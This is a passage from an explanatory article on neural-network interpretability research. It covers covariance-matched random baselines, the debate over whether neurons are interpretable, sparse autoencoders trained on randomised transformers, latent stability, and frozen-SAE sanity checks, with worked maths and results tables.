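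Planting a fooling circuit requires access to the model, so that result alone is little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. *Don't trust your eyes* also tests untampered networks. If a visualisation shows what a unit detects in photographs, the network should process the visualisation and the photographs in similar ways. In the test, the network processed them largely along different paths. This is a more general reason to doubt visualisations, because it doesn't depend on tampering.

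### Random directions of the right shape

Researchers also use random directions as a baseline for interventions, in which they change an activation and measure the effect on the model's output. The result can depend on the kind of random direction they use, as a puzzle about sparse autoencoders showed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. The difference between the original activation and this approximation is the reconstruction error.

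In 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, replaced the original activations with the SAE's versions. The model's predictions changed much more than when the activations moved the same distance in a random direction. Researchers called the errors pathological, since they seemed to hit exactly what the model was most sensitive to. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p for the next token and the new ones q:

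KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero if nothing changes, and about 0.04 if a model's probabilities for two possible tokens change from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%.

The random directions in that experiment were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and we plot its activations for many inputs as points. The points form a long, thin cloud, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. An isotropic direction falls within 45 degrees of the horizontal half the time.

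A covariance-matched direction takes the shape of the cloud into account. To get one, draw two random points u and v from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread as the real activations, and take the direction of the arrow between them:

d = (u − v)/‖u − v‖

In the example, 94% of such arrows lie within 45 degrees of the horizontal, and half lie within 6 degrees of it.

Suppose that the later layers respond only to horizontal movement, which is where the inputs differ most. For steps of equal length, horizontal movement makes up an average of 0.91 of the squared length with matched directions and 0.5 with isotropic ones. The relative gap grows quickly with the number of neurons. In a layer of 100 neurons, where one has a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1, an isotropic step puts an average of 1% of its squared length on the widest axis, while a matched step puts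 about a third there. Most of an isotropic step lies in directions in which the activations barely vary, so it is a weak baseline for almost any other change.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment on about two million tokens with matched directions. They also corrected a fault in an earlier attempt to match the spread, which had moved each activation x towards a random point t. Moving a fraction a of the way gives

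x + a(t − x) = (1 − a)x + at

so the step also erases part of the original activation. Steps of this kind changed the output more than steps between two unrelated points, which made them an unfairly harsh baseline.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original result with isotropic directions. With matched directions, the effect was generally much closer to that of the SAE's errors, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal. The agreement varied considerably between layers, so this only partly resolves the puzzle. Directions computed as the difference between two real activations gave almost the same result as the matched directions, which use two artificial points with the same spread.

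The change of baseline also weakened one argument for SAEs. Moving an activation along an SAE latent's direction always affected the output more than moving it in an isotropic direction, which suggests that SAEs find directions that the model uses. Compared with matched directions, however, some SAEs' directions had more effect and others had less. Directions from SAEs that use fewer latents at a time had more effect. One newer type of SAE, trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of just its activations, did not produce more influential directions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that its directions are more isotropic, which would weaken their effect on the output for the same reason that isotropic noise has a weak effect.

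Matched directions are a stricter control, but they still carry meaning. If an activation is a sum of concept directions, so is the difference between two activations, with some of the signs reversed. An SAE direction that does only as well as this baseline may therefore still correspond to something real. An error can also be very damaging even if it does no more damage than a realistic change of the same size. These comparisons use averages, and Lee and Heimersheim found a less clear pattern in individual cases.

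### Goodfire's case for neurons

SAEs became popular largely because neurons seemed unreadable. Many appeared to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was that networks overlap concepts to store more of them than they have neurons. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that most neurons in modern networks have an understandable job and that researchers had misread the best-known counterexamples.

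Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work on neurons. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are "easily interpretable". Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

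The InceptionV1 figure comes from comparing the neurons of the improved network with those of the original. This is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are, but it doesn't show whether neurons are more readable than other directions in the improved layer. Random directions in a digit classifier can produce tidy rows, so a last layer that separates its classes well might make many random directions look clear too. Rotating the improved layer and judging the resulting directions and the neurons in the same way, without knowing which were which, would settle whether the neurons are more readable. Testing an untrained copy would show whether any of the clarity comes from the architecture alone.

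The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute, but the headline figures in its abstract use other comparisons. Given a written description of a neuron in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A description of only the general topic could do well on that test, and the passages that most activate a random direction may also share a topic. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's stronger activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

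Within days, a LessWrong post raised the old problem of datasets. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 14 November 2026) praised the work but asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from. It argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so an explanation has to hold for unfamiliar inputs. It proposes tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks and other malicious prompts, on system prompts, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the results are wrong.

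Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a different answer to the BERT illusion, which they list among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. They look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password cracking and for another about the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron whose inputs vary between datasets may therefore still have a consistent effect.

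Tigges and colleagues also argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. A random rotation could test this claim. Keeping only the largest entry of the activation (10, 0, 0, 0) loses nothing, but one rotation turns it into (5, 5, 5, 5), where the same cut would remove three quarters of the squared length. If a model tolerates such cuts to its neurons but not to rotated coordinates, the neurons are special in a way that rows of examples cannot show.

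*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. With the rise in loss held at 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many for a person to follow.

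The same post reports a control for the selectivity of expert neurons, measured by how few distinct tokens account for their strongest activations. The neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

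## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

Many researchers turned from studying single neurons to studying the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A second language model can describe each latent and test its own descriptions, so researchers don't have to read thousands of examples themselves. In January 2025, a team at the University of Bristol applied this procedure to transformers with random weights, and the descriptions often scored about as well as those for trained models. This result may count against SAEs or only against the scores, depending on what each measures.

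### More concepts than neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so the concepts interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if only a few concepts are present at a time.

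Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A text with only the first concept, at strength 2, gives the activation (2, 0). One way to find out which concepts are present is to take the dot product of the activation with each direction and replace negative results with zero. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This identifies the right concepts but halves their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0).

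### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has to find such directions without knowing the concepts. Its encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions to rebuild the activation x:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, scaled to length one, and b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all these numbers over many activations to minimise

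‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. This penalty is needed because a dictionary with more latents than neurons can usually rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few latents. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token.

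The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E averages over tokens. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean and the SAE's average squared error is 5, the explained variance is 0.9.

A second measure is how much worse the language model's predictions become when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the originals. Bricken and colleagues tested an SAE with 4,096 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Using the rebuilt activations raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting the whole layer to zero did, so the SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution.

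### How a language model scores its descriptions

Neither measure shows whether a latent means anything. To find out, researchers have a language model describe the latent from passages that activate it, then test the description on other passages, usually by detection or fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. For a latent that fires on "black", the model should accept "a black horse" when "black" is marked and reject it when "horse" is marked.

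An older and far more expensive method, simulation, predicts a latent's activation at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

All of these scores measure how well a description fits a latent, not how much the latent reveals about the model. A latent that fires only on the word "trainers" is very easy to describe, so it can get a nearly perfect score even though it detects a word that was already in the input.

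### Five versions of Pythia

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised for a 2026 conference), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each model. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
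| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Untrained | Original random values | Original random values |
| Control | Fresh noise every time a token appears | Trained |

In the control, the word "black" enters the network as a different list of numbers each time, so its activations have no consistent connection with the text. Descriptions of its latents should do no better than guessing. If they did, something other than the text would be leaking into the scores. (All these versions change the model or its input. Other researchers leave the model trained and randomise parts of the SAE, which tests whether the SAE's own training matters.)

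Heap and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Their main SAEs were TopK SAEs with k = 32. Each had 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, or 262,144 for the largest model. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text and then scored 100 randomly chosen latents. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to write the descriptions and judge the passages.

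For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Detection results were similar. Explained variance was also broadly more similar between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the control. The scores separated the versions better in the smallest models, where latents from randomised networks scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

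Loss recovered can't be used as a test here, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes little difference to its loss. The total activity of the latents differed, particularly in the larger models, but mainly between the untrained version and the other versions. Heap and colleagues suspect this reflects the size of the weights, which training changes and their re-randomised versions preserve. Comparing the trained model only with an untrained one would have made this measure seem to detect learning, when it may only detect larger weights.

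The main result held when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as many tokens and when they varied the dictionary's size and k. In one of these checks, on the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with twice as many latents as activation entries and k = 4 reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but the descriptions of its latents scored about as well. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the latents account for much of the activation.

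The comparison relies mostly on how similar the curves look. Heap and colleagues repeated it over several random seeds only for the smallest model and did not run a formal randomisation test with many random networks. The comparison shows that the scores are a poor guide to whether a model has learned anything, but it can't rule out a small, consistent advantage for trained models.

### One token or many

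Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and calculated each token's share of the latent's total activity. They then measured the spread as the entropy of these shares, just as Hedström and colleagues measured the entropy of the scores in a saliency map.

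A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

The paper shows a few randomly chosen latents in detail, including these eight from the largest model. The randomised version is the one that kept its trained embeddings. The control's latents fire on all kinds of tokens and have entropies of about 0.45 to 0.65 on the paper's scale.

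| Version | Layer | What the latent fires on | Entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12 | Prepositions, mostly Spanish and Italian | 0.164 | 0.967 |
| Trained | 12 | Parts of file paths | 0.443 | 0.839 |
| Trained | 16 | Numbers in addresses and references | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 16 | Words to do with funerals | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Randomised | 12 | "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
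| Randomised | 12 | "unted", as in "haunted" | 0.025 | 0.926 |
| Randomised | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Randomised | 16 | "blind" | 0.151 | 0.665 |

The trained and randomised latents have similar ranges of scores, but every trained latent has a higher entropy than every randomised one. A network has to use the surrounding text to recognise house numbers in German and Swiss addresses as the same kind of thing, whereas it only has to preserve the input to recognise "record".

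Fuzzing can also give a high score to a description that is partly wrong. The "unted" latent is described as firing on the token "ol", although its examples are "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" and "haunted". The description still scored 0.926, perhaps because it adds that the token often ends a word, which is enough to reject most marks in the wrong place.

Entropy is more useful when considered together with the description scores, because high entropy also occurs in the control and so doesn't show meaning by itself. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have descriptions that scored worse. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average score over 100 latents hides this group, because the easy single-token latents raise the average in every version.

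Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not sufficient evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, and they recommend a random network as a routine baseline. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in a trained transformer beyond what they find in a random one. They present the entropy measure as preliminary, not as a direct measure of abstractness, and note that they tested one family of models and one dataset of web text.

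### Why a random network has readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that text already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many concepts, few of them present at once, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are present at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. In the example with two neurons, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate moves the three directions to (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87), which are still distinct.

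The second possibility is that random layers make activations sparser. To study this, the team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built artificial inputs from about five of them at a time. They passed these inputs, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. An SAE could represent the structured inputs with much less activity than the noise, for the same explained variance. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which were fairly easy to represent sparsely even when the input was noise. Real word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

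These experiments show that both causes are possible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer. But sparsity alone can't produce a good description score, because the language model has to predict a latent's activity from the text. The latent must therefore respond consistently to the text, which happens even in random networks as long as each token always has the same embedding.

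A simpler explanation may therefore be enough: a large SAE can give common tokens latents of their own. It can do this because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a token's embedding remains part of the total even when the layers are random. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest model had 262,144 latents, more than five per token, while those for the smallest had 32,768, fewer than one per token. This may partly explain why randomised networks scored worse at small sizes, although the paper doesn't test it.

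### Where researchers had already found a gap

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a randomised model in 2023. They randomised their one-layer model by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps the same set of weights but destroys their arrangement. Many latents from the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the tokens alone provide. According to Heap and colleagues, description scores also separated the trained and random versions well in that study, which fits their own finding that the gap is widest in small models.

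Bricken and colleagues also studied how latents affect the model's output. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, with no information about how later parts of the model use them. If a latent that fires on Hebrew text also makes Hebrew characters more likely to come next, patterns in the dataset alone can't explain the match. The team found such matches, and when they held a latent at a high value while the model generated text, the text fitted the latent's description. In an automated test, a language model used the descriptions to identify which tokens a latent made more likely. Its accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

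In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum thread about the 2025 result, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because random networks still produce single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. According to another commenter's summary, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted that the results are valid but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues draw largely the same conclusion from their entropy measure.

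The thread also contains a stronger claim, that an SAE trained on a random transformer would have no latent that tracks a token's position in the text. The commenter offers no experiment to support this, and it may be wrong for some models. GPT-2, for instance, adds a separate vector for each position to the token's embedding, and in an untrained copy those vectors would be random but still different from each other.

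### Chess positions that the moves do not show

A better test is whether the SAE recovers information that the tokens don't already contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess or Othello. The transformers were given only lists of moves, but the researchers knew the position after each move, so they could check the latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3" without relying on a language model's descriptions.

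Their coverage measure starts with a list of such facts. For chess, the basic list has 768, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and the F1 score measures how well this matches the fact:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's "on" positions in which the fact holds, and recall is the share of positions where the fact holds in which the latent is on. If a latent is on in 100 positions, 90 of which have a knight on f3, and a knight is on f3 in 120 positions overall, then precision is 0.9, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82. Coverage is the highest F1 score any latent reaches for each fact, averaged over the list of facts. Another measure tests whether the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 can be combined to reconstruct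 the whole board.

Even in these trained models, many latents reflected superficial properties, such as the presence of a particular token. But Heap and colleagues report that in chess the SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They attribute the difference from their own result to the data. Words for particular concepts are rare in text, so sparsity and meaning tend to coincide, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be rare.

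The choice of measure probably matters at least as much. Locating a knight requires combining earlier moves, as does reconstructing the Othello board, which probes could not recover from an untrained model. A dictionary of single moves would therefore do badly at locating the knight too. But a fuzzing test on the same chess latents might find little difference between the trained and random networks, since a latent that fires on one move is easy to describe. However, Karvonen and colleagues had to list the facts in advance, and they acknowledge that the results depend on what researchers think to include. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary language.

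### Latents that do not come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested something that requires neither a list of facts nor a description. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, so that only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. They then took each latent in one SAE and checked in how many of the other 95 a similar latent appeared:

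p = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with this one) / 95

They called a latent stable if p was at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if p was at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Chance matches are not a concern at the cosine threshold used, because GPT-2's activations have 768 entries and the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given latent. In the trained GPT-2, about 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

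When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of thresholds. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still get high detection scores. Recurrence therefore distinguished the two models, which description scores would not have done reliably.

The size of the dictionary may explain why the latents don't recur, even if they mostly stand for single tokens, which are the same every time. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents, so many tokens would have to share a latent. In a trained model, related tokens have similar embeddings, so SAEs would tend to group them in the same way. Random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so each SAE might group the tokens differently. If this is right, a random model's latents would recur more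 often with a larger dictionary, and the test would separate trained from random models less well. Gerasimov and colleagues report the random-model comparison only for their main setup.

Within the trained model, latents that recurred (stable latents) also differed from those that did not (unstable latents) in their descriptions and their effect on predictions. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Switching off unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

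An unstable latent can still reflect something real. If several concepts lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions. The researchers tested this on an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary directions almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space, although the individual directions differed.

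Instability also depends on the SAE. On the trained GPT-2, SAEs with an activity penalty instead of TopK had fewer than 1% unstable latents, but they explained less of the variance. On a middle layer of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, 47% of the 65,536 latents in a TopK SAE were unstable. A high share of unstable latents therefore does not prove that a model has learned nothing, and a researcher who wants to use recurrence as a test needs to compare the result with an SAE trained with the same settings on a random model.

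## Sparse autoencoders with randomly fixed parts

The Bristol team trained SAEs as usual on a randomised language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a trained language model, held one half of each SAE at or near random values, and trained the other half. The results came close to those of fully trained SAEs on several standard tests.

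### Three ways to freeze an SAE

In the frozen-decoder baseline, each latent keeps its random initial direction and only the encoder learns. The frozen-encoder baseline trains only the decoder, so random weights determine when each latent fires. In the third baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely and each latent's direction can change, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

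Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, two open language models. They used 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE. On Gemma, each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 for each entry in the activation. The main experiments used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the most active latents across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

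The team tried both isotropic and covariance-matched random directions and used whichever worked better for each baseline. Covariance-matched directions worked better for the frozen decoder, raising its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 in one case. The "random" part of that baseline therefore already contains some information about the real activations, namely their covariance.

Besides reconstruction, there were three tests:

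- The description score is accuracy at detection, with GPT-4o-mini as both describer and judge, for 200 latents and 100 passages each. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing scores 0.5.
- Sparse probing picks the one latent (or the five) whose activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trains a linear probe on those alone.
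- Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts survive.

### Which baseline came close on which test

The abstract compares baselines with fully trained SAEs on three measures, using scores from two different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.88 in the main text), against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. The soft-frozen decoder also had the best reconstruction of the baselines, explaining 0.79 of the variance against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents per token,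 show that no single baseline did well on everything.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The gap is wider for probes on five latents. The best baseline scores 0.052 below the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, scores 0.126 below it. Across both designs and all three layers, the best baseline's five-latent score was 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained SAE's.

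The editing scores make the SAEs look more alike than they are, because an edit that does nothing already scores 0.5. It never changes the targeted fact and always preserves the others, which gives (0 + 1)/2. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. At Gemma's layer 19 and Llama's layer 16, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the trained SAEs could barely do the task either. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats layer 12 as the informative comparison. At that layer, the fully trained SAE is 0.22 above the do-nothing score and the frozen decoder is only 0.05 above it.

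Each version had three random seeds. One-sided significance tests favoured the fully trained SAE in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

### What each test reads

Sparse probing and description scores use only the activity of the latents, which the encoder computes, so they don't depend on the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) demonstrated this on a published SAE for layer 12 of the same Gemma model. One copy had its decoder directions shuffled, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Another copy had entirely random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

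| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not affect probing or descriptions but ruined causal editing. The editing scores fall below 0.5 because a bad edit also damages the facts it should preserve. The random SAE scored lower on all three tests, but its probing score of 0.744 is far enough above chance that a reader could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

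A sparse autoencoder can do well on probing or descriptions even when its decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so these two scores cannot validate the directions in the decoder. This matters because researchers use those directions to steer models. The result does not show that random latents are as interpretable as learned ones, because the scores test the encoder, which learned from 500 million tokens of real activations.

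The frozen encoder tests that, and it did worse. Its one-latent probing score was 0.638, against 0.721 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some of its latents still had convincing descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. This would also explain the good probing scores, since each probe uses the best latent for its concept.

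Chanin also tested how reliable the scores are. Two single runs of one-latent probing on the same SAE had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was meaningful, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Averaging over seeds, as the frozen-baseline study did, reduces that noise. Probing also can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. On synthetic data with known features, probes on 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

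Probing was nevertheless among the better tests in the audit, particularly in a version with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin advises against using two others. Spurious correlation removal measures whether switching off some latents rids a probe of a bias, such as relying on gender to predict a profession. On synthetic data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off latents harms the probe for one class without harming it for the others. When the test switched off 50 or more latents, its scores fell as the SAEs trained.

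### A direction that stays close to its random start

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing, both of which use the decoder. How much this counts against SAEs depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder's directions are.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had moved little. They call this lazy training, meaning that the SAE improves through small adjustments to its random start without finding new directions. They also give a probability argument. In n dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least τ with a given feature is at most

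exp(−nτ²/2)

With Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and τ = 0.8, this is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. Even with 73,728 latents, almost certainly none starts close enough to an arbitrary feature to reach it. The team concludes that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions.

The calculation is right, but it only rules out pointing exactly at the feature. A direction v of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start u can be written as

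v = 0.8u + 0.6w

where w is perpendicular to u and has length one. Training can choose w freely among the other 2,303 dimensions. Since a random u is almost perpendicular to any given feature, w can point almost exactly at it, and v then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is an enormous departure from chance.

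Several latents can do better together. Suppose that k of them fire at once with equal strength, share the same w and have unrelated starting directions. The learned parts add up to 0.6k, but the random parts partly cancel and grow only as 0.8√k. The cosine between their sum and the feature is

0.6k / √(0.36k² + 0.64k)

which is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten. With 32 latents per dimension, an SAE might have enough to spare for this. The formula shows only that it is possible. Korznikov and colleagues have a different hypothesis, in which the encoder mainly selects useful items from a large random dictionary, and they do not claim to have confirmed it.

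They also tried stricter limits on the same BatchTopK SAE. The table below adds the fully frozen version with isotropic directions and shows the largest learned part that each limit allows.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
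| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The paper notes that probing and editing scores barely fall when the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and treats this as further evidence that the tests don't require learned directions. But the top row suggests that editing does need a modest learned part in each direction. Going from no learned part to one of at most 0.31 accounts for over 70% of the improvement between the frozen and soft-frozen decoders, in both editing and explained variance. Editing scores vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so the smaller steps in that column may be noise, but the first step is much larger. Probing, which ignores the decoder, shows no such pattern.

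### Recovering features that researchers planted

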